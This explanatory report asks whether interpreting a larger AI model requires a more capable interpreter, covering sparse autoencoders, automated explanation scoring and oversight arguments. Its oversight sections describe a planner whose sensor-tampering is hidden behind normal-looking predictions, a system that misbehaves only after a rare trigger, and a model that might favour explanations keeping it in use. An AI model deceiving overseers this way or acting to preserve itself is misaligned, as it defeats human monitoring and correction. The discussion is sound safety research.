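# Does interpreting a larger AI model require a larger interpreter?

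## What it means for interpretability to keep up with model size

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are learned during training rather than written by engineers. A language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This report calls the network being studied the subject model and whoever or whatever produces the explanation the interpreter. The interpreter can be a person, another AI model, or a system that combines both with tools and stored notes.

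In one sense, a model's parameters are already a complete explanation of it, since they determine everything it does, but there are too many for a person to read. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) estimates that a person reading round the clock at 238 words a minute would get through about 4 billion bits of text in a year. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is tiny by 2026 standards, fills 28 billion bits even after compression to 4 bits per parameter. Reading it would take seven years, and the reader would still have seen only numbers. Researchers therefore look for shorter explanations, one piece of the model at a time. A larger model has more pieces, but it is much less obvious that its pieces are harder to explain.

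### The parts of a network

The most obvious piece of a model is the neuron. It takes a weighted sum of many numbers and passes on one number, its activation, which is high for some inputs and close to zero for most. Some neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as the curve-detecting neurons in an image classifier that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They add that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

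A feature is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its internal activity, usually a pattern across many neurons. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that is active on the tokens "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris". A good explanation of this direction would be "city names".

Features need not line up with neurons, because a network can store more features than it has neurons. This is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was rare enough, it stored all five in directions that partly overlapped. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature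 looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Superposition would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network trained to undo this packing. It learns to rewrite a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, and to rebuild the original activity from them. A layer's response to "Paris" might then be rewritten as "city names" plus a few dozen other features, instead of thousands of unlabelled numbers. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model. Li and colleagues used a dictionary of about 131,000 features for each layer of an 8-billion-parameter model.

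A circuit is a group of parts in a model that carry out a computation together. For example, a very small circuit can compute the absolute value of a number x. One neuron passes on x when x is positive, another passes on −x when x is negative, and the next layer adds their outputs. A perfect description of either neuron alone would not mention absolute values.

This is why interpretability involves two jobs. Factorisation splits the network into parts that an interpreter can understand one at a time, "without fitting the whole thing in our heads", as Elhage and colleagues put it. Composition works out what those parts do together. How much composition a project needs depends on how much of the model's behaviour it aims to explain. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, distinguish tracing why a model behaved as it did on one example from analysing its circuits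 globally to reason about the model more broadly.

### How one model explains the parts of another

People used to inspect neurons by hand, which is impractical for a network with hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 instead, and most later work follows their procedure.

Automated interpretability starts by running the subject model over a large body of text and recording where the chosen part, such as a neuron, is active. According to *Automated Interpretability*, course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), Bills and colleagues used 50,000 texts for the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL and kept the 20 that activated the neuron most. A language model called the explainer then reads these texts, with the activations marked, and writes a short description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions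 of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), shows a feature that is active in "will return to about its", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat". The explainer described it as prepositions and verbs of directional movement or change, often indicating a return or reversal.

Next comes the test. A second model, the simulator, receives the description and some text but no activations, and predicts how active the part will be on each token. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between prediction and fact. With a for the true activation on a token, p for the predicted one, and bars for averages over all tokens:

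r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the part, and 0 means they are unrelated to it. Because token-by-token prediction takes a lot of computation, Paulo and colleagues introduced less demanding tests. In detection, a model decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, it decides whether the tokens marked in the passage are the ones that activate the feature. *DECODE* (2026) describes the use of separate explainers and scorers as current practice, and justifies scoring on the grounds that explainers are prone to unfaithful explanations.

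### What the score leaves out

A wrong explanation of a neuron can get a perfect score on the standard test. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" and an explanation that reads "year 2000 and 2001". The test uses five texts that activate the neuron strongly and five random ones. For simplicity, each text here counts as 1 if the neuron is active on it and 0 if not. If none of the random texts contains "2001", every prediction is right and the correlation r between predicted and actual values is 1. If one does, r falls to about 0.82, but very few random texts contain "2001", so the error nearly always goes undetected.

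Real explanations have the same weakness. Huang and colleagues sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8 and built test sentences from each explanation. The neurons were active in 64% of the cases where their explanations implied they would be, and the explanations covered only half of the cases where the neurons were active. Among these 300, higher-scoring explanations were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

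The score also doesn't measure what a part does to the rest of the network. OpenAI's announcement of the paper by Bills and colleagues gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it could add one to a count of sentences. The same description would fit in either case and get the same score. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite case, a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

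Bills and colleagues proposed testing for effects directly with an ablation score, which overwrites the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions and measures how far the subject model's output shifts. The score is 1 if the output does not change, and 0 if the predictions do no better than the neuron's average activity. This takes much more computing, so they mostly used correlation, which they judged a reasonable proxy. But when Huang and colleagues swapped activations between inputs, they found little or no evidence that the neurons caused the behaviour their explanations implied. More recently, *From Input to Output* (2026) has given each feature separate scores for what triggers it, what it promotes in the output, and whether the account linking the two is sound.

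Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A random network has learned nothing, yet in many settings its features scored about as well as those of the trained model. The gap was narrower in the larger models than in the smallest ones. The random networks' features tended to respond to just one or a few distinct tokens, which made them easy to describe. So if scores hold steady as the subject model grows, the learned computation may have stayed easy to explain, or the scores may reflect simple patterns already present in the text.

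Comparing scores from different papers is also risky. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of text, the random sample, the explainer and the wording together moved scores more than the autoencoder's design did, on all four metrics they tried. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 features of a small model. In most of the positive examples, the feature peaked on the centre token. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the centre token was marked, without reading the explanation, reached an accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language-model scorers. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the test's code.) The scorers showed little sign of using this shortcut, and on natural text without it, one scorer had a correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with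 shuffled ones. The score therefore does measure something, but it needs a baseline for comparison before anyone relies on it.

And it grades parts one at a time. Both neurons in the absolute-value circuit could score 1 while nobody had noticed the circuit.

### Three claims about a larger subject

The claim that a larger model needs a larger interpreter can mean at least three things, and people often treat an argument for one as an argument for another.

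The weakest claim is that interpreting a larger model to a stated standard takes more computing and human time in total. A stronger claim is about the capability threshold, which is the least capability an interpreter needs to reach a stated accuracy on a stated task. On this claim, the threshold rises with the size of the model being interpreted, so an interpreter good enough for today's models will fail on later ones. The strongest claim is that the threshold is higher than the model's own capability, so only a system more capable than the model can interpret it.

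The total cost of interpretation can grow without the explainer needing to be more capable. Paulo and colleagues estimate that their setup, with one fixed explainer of 70 billion parameters, would cost $200 to interpret a million features. At the same rate, five million features would cost $1,000. If the extra features are no harder than the first million, the same explainer can interpret them, and with enough copies running in parallel the job need not take longer. But adding copies does not make the explainer more capable. If a feature tracks a distinction in organic chemistry that the explainer cannot recognise, every copy will describe it poorly.

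The threshold could also rise but stay below the subject's capability, so that a much more capable subject needs a somewhat more capable interpreter, though one still far less capable than the subject. Or the threshold might be flat but higher than a weak subject's capability, because describing text patterns in good English takes more skill than that subject has. GPT-4 explaining GPT-2 XL fits this last possibility as well as it fits any other. GPT-4 was far more capable than GPT-2 XL, so a gap that large is sufficient for the scores obtained, but the result doesn't show whether any gap was necessary.

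Which claim is right depends mostly on whether larger models contain concepts or combinations of parts that a weaker interpreter cannot grasp, or just more parts of a familiar kind.

### Which kind of "larger"

"Larger" can refer to a model's number of parameters, its capability, or the computing time it spends on a task when someone uses it. These often rise together, but one can change without the others. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, describes extra training on a small amount of high-quality code and mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 24.0% on a set of school-level maths problems without gaining any parameters, while the largest model, at 405 billion, barely improved. When Paulo and colleagues let their explainer reason in writing before answering, it used much more computing, but its explanations did not improve significantly.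 An interpreter with fewer parameters than its subject may therefore still be more capable at the task in hand.

Even parameter count, the simplest of these measures, does not translate directly into a number of parts, as two Llama 3.1 models show. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists the three weight matrices connected to the neurons in each layer of the 8B model. Two of them map the layer's internal state, a list of 4,096 numbers, to the 14,336 neurons, and the third maps the result back. Each neuron therefore has 3 × 4,096 = 12,288 weights. The same calculation applies to the 70B model, using the dimensions in Meta's report.

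| | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion | about 9 times |
| Layers | 32 | 80 | 2.5 times |
| Neurons per layer | 14,336 | 28,672 | 2 times |
| Neurons in total | 458,752 | 2,293,760 | 5 times |
| Weights attached to each neuron | 12,288 | 24,576 | 2 times |
| Weights attached to all neurons | 5.6 billion | 56.4 billion | 10 times |

With five times as many neurons and twice as many weights per neuron, the larger model has ten times as many neuron weights. Its other components grow more slowly, so its total number of weights is about nine times as large.

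Whether the typical part has grown depends on what counts as a part and how its size is measured. If an explainer reads 20 strongly activating texts per neuron, then by that measure each neuron is the same size as before, and there are five times as many of them. Only an experiment can settle whether the patterns in those texts are equally easy to put into words. An interpreter that tries to explain a neuron from its connections has twice as much to account for. If the part is a whole layer, each layer has four times as many neuron weights, and there are two and a half times as many layers. A single weight never grows, but there are nine times as many weights and almost nothing to say about any one of them. With the features of a sparse autoencoder, whoever trains the dictionary chooses how many parts there are.

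## Arguments that the interpreter must be the more capable system

The number of parts in a model indicates how much work it takes to interpret, but not how capable the interpreter must be. The arguments that an interpreter must be at least as capable as the model it interprets come mostly from writing about how people could supervise machines more capable than themselves. Some of these arguments need adapting before they apply to interpretability.

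### Containment

One argument is that an interpreter smaller than its subject cannot store a complete model of it, because such a model holds at least as much information as the subject does. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, make a related point about agents that are part of the world they reason about, whose models have to fit inside that world. An interpreter is usually separate from its subject, so the point applies to interpreters only when they are smaller than their subjects.

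The conclusion follows, but it concerns storage, not capability. A hard drive can hold every weight of a 70-billion-parameter model without explaining any of them, and an interpreter with little memory of its own can use external storage. The extreme case is the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with a short, fixed list of rules and an unlimited tape. It can run any other machine's program, however complicated, once that program is written on the tape. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) mentions in *Towards formalizing universality* that it does so with only a modest slowdown. A small interpreter with a lot of external storage might still fail, since running a program is different from explaining it, but its size alone would not be the reason.

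An interpreter can also read a network one piece at a time, as an auditor can check accounts that nobody could memorise. How much it must hold in memory at once as the network grows depends on how separable the pieces are, and the containment argument has no premise about separability.

Besides, few people want a complete model, since the weights already are one. *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?* (Sarkar, 2022) treats explanation as lossy compression. Too much information overwhelms readers, so explanations have a maximum useful length, while models keep growing. An explanation that the round-the-clock reader described earlier could finish in a year would have to compress a 7-billion-parameter model 7-fold and a 70-billion-parameter model 70-fold. Sarkar concludes that explanations of larger models lose more detail and match the models' computation less closely.

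How much this matters depends on which details are lost. Sarkar points out that the Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid flows without describing its particles. If a large network has a similar level of description, 70-fold compression may lose very little of importance. Sarkar also mentions the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. In that case, the parameter count is an overestimate of how much there is to explain. But nobody has shown that every large network has such a level of description, and a short account could leave out a detail its reader needs.

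### Predicting a stronger player

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argues that IBM's programmers could not have predicted the exact moves of Deep Blue, their program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as it did by making the same moves, and its programmers could not play that well. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, sets out the argument. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. His editor rejected it, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write that story.

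This applies to interpreters only if explaining a system requires predicting what it will do. In that case, an interpreter that could explain a stronger system would be just as strong as that system, which contradicts the assumption that the interpreter is weaker.

The added premise is doubtful. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to predictions made "without machine aid". In a comment below the entry, a reader points out that a person could in principle work out each of Deep Blue's moves by following its program on paper, though the reader admits this would take an unfeasible amount of time. An AI interpreter with a copy of its subject can get any output it wants in about the time it takes to run the subject. Its task is to find out how the subject produced that output.

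Yudkowsky concluded that people can still know something about a stronger player. Suppose a chess player assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves before every turn, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to those probabilities. The player's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a surprising move, it has probably found something the player missed, whereas a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. So the player knows that Deep Blue selects moves that tend to win, which no list of move probabilities contains.

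However, Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rule by which it chose its moves. Nobody wrote the rules inside a trained network, so the interpreter has to find them. Deep Blue shows that weaker players can understand a stronger one that they built, but not that they could have worked out the same things from the finished machine.

Running the subject also has a limit, because it reveals behaviour only on the inputs that somebody tries. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, gives the deliberately silly example of a system that behaves well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a product of two very large primes. A tester who cannot factor the number cannot trigger the bad behaviour, so ordinary test runs would look fine. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an attempt to estimate the probability of rare failures from the learned algorithm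 itself, even when no sampled run contains one. Such an estimate is a kind of prediction that running the subject more often does not replace, but it is a single number about the subject's overall behaviour, which is far less than a prediction of every move in a game.

### Judging an agent that knows more

Christiano's problem of informed oversight comes closest to a direct argument for a stronger interpreter. An overseer trains an AI agent by scoring its actions, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. If the agent knows something relevant that the overseer doesn't, a bad action can get a high score, and training will reinforce it. The overseer therefore has to know everything the agent knows that is relevant to judging its actions.

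In an early version of the problem, Christiano assumed that the overseer was smarter than the agent, but his example of plagiarism shows why that may not be enough for it to notice and penalise bad behaviour. An agent that is supposed to write original fiction copies from one obscure book. The agent knows which book it copied, but the overseer would have to search through all of them. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes the same difficulty with a strong agent B that rewards a weaker agent A for an output y according to B(y), its estimate of the output's true value U(y). Maximising B(y) amounts to maximising U(y) only if B's estimate is efficient relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot tell where that estimate is wrong. A may be able to tell even when B is smarter in general.

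The assumption also suited the training schemes that interested Christiano, where the overseer is a person or team with AI assistance and can grow along with the agent. If the overseer always knows at least as much as the agent, its scores are trustworthy. Let the reward for an action a be r = E[U(a)], the value the overseer expects the action to have. If the agent picks a₁ over a₂ because a₁ has the higher reward, then the overseer expects a₁ to be better. Anyone who trusts the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and their own should expect the same.

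Christiano then tried to define what it would take to deserve that trust. He starts from what a computation "knows", which he infers from how its behaviour depends on the facts. For example, suppose a program outputs 1 for the number 113,327 and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime. The program can then count as knowing that 113,327 is prime, although Christiano warns that this criterion isn't precise. Write 𝔼 for an observer's expectations, 𝔼¹ for the overseer's and 𝔼² for the subject's. The overseer's beliefs dominate the subject's, in the observer's eyes, if

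𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. If the observer hears that the overseer puts the chance of rain at 70% and the subject puts it at 40%, the observer should settle on 70%. Knowing the subject's opinion as well must not change this.

No fixed overseer can pass this test against every subject, because computations can have arbitrarily sophisticated beliefs. The overseer has to grow with its subject and stay ahead of it. This is the strongest of the three claims about larger subjects. Christiano hopes that the overseer can stay just slightly ahead. He suggests as a target that a system with a budget of kn should dominate one of the same kind with a budget of n, for some constant k greater than 1. The overseer would then be larger than its subject by a constant factor.

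Two points weaken this conclusion. First, the overseer is a whole system, which may include the subject. In Christiano's practical version, the overseer uses the subject's computation as a hint, and its components can share the subject's weights and activations. A person with good tools and a copy of the subject might then count as the more capable system, even if the person alone is far less capable. Second, Christiano has said that the overseer must find out which facts the model knows, which is narrower than understanding everything the model does. He gives the example of linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data. Fitting such a model is much easier than designing it by hand, but the fitted model probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't.

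More importantly, the argument is about a model that training pushes toward its overseer's mistakes. It applies in full when developers use an interpreter's findings to decide what to reward. A finished model's weights do not change in response to whoever studies them, so the interpreter can miss a fact without training having steered the model toward that gap.

Even during training, an overseer may not need to catch every bad action. William Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes a method that catches forbidden actions with some probability above zero and a penalty that rises as that probability falls. If a forbidden action gains the agent 1 point and the overseer catches it once in a thousand times, a penalty of 2,000 points lowers the expected reward to 1 − 2,000/1,000 = −1. This requires much less of the overseer than knowing everything the agent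 knows. However, it makes false alarms a serious problem, because a detector that flagged harmless actions just as often would discourage them just as much. The method fails if the overseer can never recognise a forbidden action, since no penalty is then large enough to deter it.

A later version of the problem is about extracting knowledge that the subject already has. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses it to find actions that lead to good-looking futures, and some of these actions tamper with the cameras. The model represents the tampering internally, although the footage it predicts looks fine. An interpreter that could extract this fact would not have to discover it independently, so it could be less capable than the model at predicting the world. It would still need a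 way to recognise the fact inside the network, which is harder if the fact involves concepts the interpreter has not learned.

### Concepts that people lack

Shah objects to the hope of understanding advanced systems in full detail. When he was writing, researchers mostly studied systems less capable than people, and they already had the concepts they needed to describe them. But a system that outperforms people may do so partly by using concepts people don't have. An interpreter that cannot learn these concepts could not adequately describe the parts of the system that use them.

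He mentions AlphaGo's move 37, which surprised human experts when Google DeepMind's Go program played the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. An interpreter with an ordinary grasp of Go could report the move but might not be able to explain why it was good. However, AlphaGo combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. A surprising move could result from examining more positions, without involving any concept that strong players lack, so move 37 is more useful as an illustration of the worry than as evidence for it.

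Daniel Filan, who was then doing a PhD on making networks transparent, conceded to Shah that unfamiliar concepts would probably make the work harder. He added that once researchers understand a new concept, they can use it again in other systems. People also learn many ideas they could never have come up with. Most users of calculus, for example, would not have invented it. The interpreter would then need to be capable enough to learn a concept, mainly the first time it comes up. How much reuse helps depends on whether successive models share concepts. If each generation adds new ones, the newest models will always contain some that nobody has learned yet.

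Shah expected the problem to arise sooner in domains that are not natural to people, such as DNA, protein folding and the structure of drugs. Filan replied that specialists usually understand the data their systems take in. Someone who understands the inputs can describe what the first modules do with them, then describe the next modules in terms of the first, and so on to the output. This procedure guarantees that every concept in the network has a definition in familiar terms, but the definition may be too long to be useful, like a definition of a strong position in Go that lists every strong arrangement of stones.

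Christiano gives an example in which even the definition is hard to find, a hypothetical program that forecasts whether the stock market will rise. The program fills in a large table of numbers under certain constraints, choosing the table that maximises a quantity called the log determinant, and reads its forecast off one entry. Other entries correspond to beliefs about other facts, but they are unlabelled. Christiano notes that finding an argument for why the program works could be much harder than finding the program, and that a comprehensible version of the argument could be much longer than the program.

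Christiano suggests that an interpreter could do without the argument. It could learn from the program's track record that the forecasts are good, then look for labels that make sense of the constraints on the table. He hopes that this search would not be much harder than the search that produced the program, though he calls his discussion speculative. If he is right, the interpreter is limited by the amount of searching that went into training the subject. That amount may grow enormously with the subject's size, but an interpreter could in principle match it with computing time, without being better than the subject at forecasting.

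### A design too tangled to read

An interpreter might recognise every concept in a network and still be unable to follow how the concepts interact. Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, guessed that this would happen to anyone who tried to rewrite a human-level AI as readable code, if the AI had been selected for capability but not for being easy to understand. He expected the result to have so many modules and interactions between them that no team of people could understand it. He called it "spaghetti code written by a superintelligence", where the superintelligence is the training process.

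Dai's guess doesn't specify how capable the interpreter would have to be. A process that understands nothing can produce tangled code, and a program can be tangled without being good at anything. So on this argument, the demands on the interpreter depend on the subject's structure. More capable models might be more tangled, but that claim needs separate evidence. If the interactions are numerous but individually simple, more copies of the same interpreter can share the work. A more capable interpreter becomes necessary when understanding one module requires keeping many others in mind at once.

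Filan answered that developers could plausibly steer an advanced system toward a simple structure by rewarding that structure during training, and he pointed out that few people had tried. Developers would only have to understand the systems they build, which is much easier than understanding every possible system. He also suspected that intelligence has a fairly simple mathematical core, though he allowed that some intelligent systems might lack it. Another participant objected that practical systems consist largely of tricks for saving computation, so the core would explain little of what they do. Filan replied that such tricks often have a mathematical structure too.

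Shah was sceptical about how far training for simplicity can go. He discussed an experiment that trained neural networks so that small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions, could stand in for them. When recognising certain speech sounds, the neural network scored about 0.95 and the decision tree about 0.75, while random guessing would score 0.5. Filan agreed that the method didn't work very well but noted that it was the first of its kind. One weak result is little evidence about later methods, though it suggests that some readable substitutes lose a good part of what makes networks useful.

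Filan also proposed that when an explanation of a module is nearly right, and the module would be safe if it worked as described, developers could retrain it to match the explanation more closely. Shah replied that they might as well replace the module with the explanation, if the explanation runs fast enough. He guessed that this would not work very well, because simplified accounts of a network may always leave out something that matters.

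### If explanation never catches up

Sarkar thinks explainability is probably a race against complexity that may never be won, but that this is less of a problem than it seems. People build larger models because they perform better, usually before anyone knows how to explain them. Explanations take labour and computing time, which many customers would rather not pay for. In everyday uses such as search suggestions and film recommendations, people seldom want an explanation.

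Sarkar also compares models with people, who explain themselves well enough without access to their own neurons. An employee who arrives late and blames a cancelled bus has given a good explanation. Such explanations work because they answer a particular question in a particular context, and an interpreter that answers particular questions can likewise leave out most of the network. But Sarkar adds that people choose their explanations with some purpose in mind, and that a model of comparable complexity could come to favour explanations that help keep it in use. An interpreter that relied on the model's own explanations would need a way to check them.

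Part of Sarkar's pessimism depends on the interpreter being human. He calculates that checking the labels of the 14 million pictures in ImageNet, a dataset for training image classifiers, would take fifty people nearly 300 days at 30 seconds a picture, and he describes datasets of this size as unknowable at human scale. But most of these checks are easy and take long only because there are so many, so AI interpreters working in parallel could finish them quickly. Sarkar's reassurance is also limited to uses where an unexplained mistake does little harm. He accepts that explanation is essential where errors are serious, and notes that the same general-purpose model may be used in both settings.

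### Which claim each argument supports

Only the informed oversight argument supports the claim that the interpreter must be more capable than its subject in a situation that real interpreters are likely to face. The prediction argument also supports the need for a more capable interpreter, but only when the interpreter cannot run the subject. The table lists the strongest conclusion each argument supports and the condition it requires.

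| Argument | Most that it supports | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Total cost grows | The interpreter can store notes and work in sequence |
| Prediction | The interpreter must be more capable than the subject | It has to predict exact outputs without running the subject |
| Informed oversight | The interpreter must be more capable than the subject | Training rewards the subject according to the interpreter's judgement, and the interpreter may include the subject |
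| Unfamiliar concepts | The capability threshold rises | Larger models keep adding concepts that a weaker interpreter cannot learn |
| Tangled design | The capability threshold rises | Understanding one module requires keeping many others in mind |
| Sarkar's race against complexity | Total cost grows | Readers insist on the same level of detail for larger models |

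## The argument that effort per part stays constant

The case for a fixed interpreter starts from how people understand ordinary software. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) compares interpreting a network to reverse engineering a compiled program, or working out what the program does from its machine code. The network's parameters correspond to the machine code, and its activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. Olah points out that compiled programs can be as large as an operating system, and that people often eventually understand them.

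### Why an interpreter has to split the network

An interpreter can't understand a network by checking its behavior on every input, because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. An input with just 300 independent yes-or-no properties can take 2³⁰⁰ forms, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the usual estimates for atoms in the observable universe. Olah once hoped that studying only realistic inputs would be enough, but he now thinks there are still far too many, since almost any object could enter almost any photograph from any side.

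Researchers can avoid the problem by studying toy networks with few inputs, or by explaining how a network behaves near one input. Neither approach explains a large network as a whole. Reverse engineers succeed because a program's code describes its behaviour on all inputs without listing them, and a network's parameters do the same.

But a parameter means little by itself. Olah compares it to the line of code y = x + 5, which a reader can't understand without knowing what x and y stand for. A parameter determines how strongly one activation affects a later one, so an interpreter has to know what both activations represent. A layer has thousands of activations, with again too many possible combinations to survey. Reverse engineers handle the same problem in computer memory by dividing the memory into variables and working out what each one means. Olah concludes that, apart from some special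 cases, interpreters must likewise divide a network's activity into "independently understandable pieces".

If such pieces exist, an interpreter has far less to work through. In the example with 300 yes-or-no properties, it would need to learn 300 meanings and consider at most 44,850 pairs, instead of 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

Olah considers coherent variables more basic than modularity, the division of a program into separate functions. A program written as one giant function would be hard to follow, but he finds the thought of a program without coherent variables "terrifying". He adds that once every feature has a meaning, an interpreter can read each parameter separately, as a link between two features.

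### From separate parts to a fixed interpreter

Olah's essay is about what makes interpretation possible at all, and he expects the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. He doesn't discuss how capable the interpreter has to be. His argument gives an answer only with some further assumptions. Suppose that explaining one part takes at most an amount of effort c, that explaining one link takes at most e, and that each part has at most k links, however large the network is. A network with n parts then costs at most

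n(c + ke)

to explain, which is linear in n. The capability threshold depends on the hardest single part or link, and the number of parts doesn't affect it. If the hardest part in a network of a million parts is no harder than the hardest in a network of a thousand, the same interpreter can handle both.

Combining descriptions of the parts into an account of the whole network need not increase the effort per part. An interpreter could summarise the parts in groups of ten, then summarise those summaries in groups of ten, and continue until one summary remains. For 10,000 parts this takes 1,000 + 100 + 10 + 1 = 1,111 summaries, each of which requires reading only ten short descriptions. A network with ten times as many parts needs about ten times as many summaries and one more level.

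This argument requires that each part has bounded complexity and interacts with few others, that somebody can find this way of splitting the model, and that the summaries are accurate at every level. Any of these conditions could fail.

### Parts of bounded complexity

Larger models might contain parts that are individually harder to explain, for instance because they represent concepts the interpreter cannot learn. Olah's attempts to define a feature show why this is difficult to rule out. If features are defined as properties of the input that people can put into words, every feature is understandable, but some of the network's activity may not consist of features. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units into which a network's activity divides, whatever they are. This definition could cover the whole network, but the interpreter may be unable to understand some of the units.

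A good average is not enough to meet the condition. If the interpreter cannot explain one part in a thousand, it will leave a thousand parts unexplained in a network of a million. How much this matters depends on what those parts do.

### Few interactions

The number of links to explain depends heavily on how many parts each one interacts with.

| What interacts | 1,000 parts | 10,000 parts | Increase |
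|---|---|---|---|
| Each part has 10 links | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 times |
| Every pair of parts | 499,500 | 49,995,000 | about 100 times |
| Every group of three parts | 166 million | 167 billion | about 1,000 times |

If all pairs of parts interact, growing a model from 1,000 parts to 10,000 raises the number of links per part from 999 to 9,999. The effort per part then grows about tenfold, even though each link is no harder to interpret. As with the tangled designs discussed earlier, this requires a more capable interpreter only if the effect of one link depends on many others.

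Superposition makes it harder for features to have few interactions. A parameter links just two features only if features line up with neurons. If one neuron contributes to five features and another contributes to four, the weight between them contributes to 20 links between features.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose that interference between overlapping features adds error to a language model's predictions in inverse proportion to the width of its layers. Doubling the width would then halve this error, but some interference would remain. They present this as a plausible hypothesis that needs more testing. Even if it is correct, a smaller prediction error doesn't necessarily mean fewer links for an interpreter to sort out.

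### A split that somebody can find

Computer memory is fairly easy to divide into variables because programmers prefer tidy layouts and hardware often handles them more efficiently. Neural networks have a weaker tendency toward tidy layouts. Their activation functions act on one neuron at a time, which according to Olah often encourages features to line up with neurons. Superposition works against this tendency, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for features in the activations.

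A good way to split a network into parts could exist but be impractical to find. Daniel Filan listed this among the weaknesses of his own approach. He could imagine that no method would extract some of the necessary information from a typical network in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. Each part might then be easy to explain once separated, but separating the parts would take more computing power than anyone has.

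Developers might instead look for networks that are easy to split. Filan cited research suggesting that many models perform about equally well on the same task, and he hoped that some of them would be interpretable. Shah objected that by the same reasoning, some NBA players must be short because there are many NBA players. Filan accepted that the existence of many good models doesn't guarantee an interpretable one, but he still found it suggestive that there are so many.

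### Summaries that stay accurate

Small errors add up when one summary depends on another. If each of 100 chained summaries is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, the whole chain is right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. For the whole chain to be right 90% of the time, the interpreter could make only about one error per thousand summaries. A chain ten times as long would require an error rate ten times lower for the same reliability. A larger subject model could therefore require a more capable interpreter even if no part became harder to explain.

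Suppose 10,000 parts are summarized in groups of ten, level by level, until one summary remains, and each summary independently has a 99% chance of being right. A question that follows one branch from the parts to the top depends on only four summaries, which are all right about 96% of the time. But a claim about the entire network, such as that it contains no dangerous mechanism, may depend on all 1,111 summaries, and the chance that they are all right is about 1 in 70,000.

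Checking each step could compensate for a mediocre interpreter. If three interpreters summarise each step independently and the majority wins, the error rate per step falls from 1% to about 0.03%, and the chain of 100 steps is right about 97% of the time. This triples the work without requiring a more capable interpreter. However, three copies of one model are likely to make many of the same errors, and voting cannot correct an error that all three make.

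Filan hoped that if developers retrained modules separately to match their explanations, the remaining errors would be uncorrelated and merely make the system perform worse. Shah was less optimistic, noting that programmers presumably understand the code they write, but it is still full of bugs.

The necessary chain length also depends on how computation is organised within a network. Liu and Gore cite evidence that each layer of a language model makes a small, similar adjustment, rather than building on earlier layers in a deep hierarchy, and that the errors of different layers partly average out. Chains of explanation might then be shorter than one would expect from the number of layers, but a single layer would be a poor choice of part, since many layers would share each task.

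### The laptop

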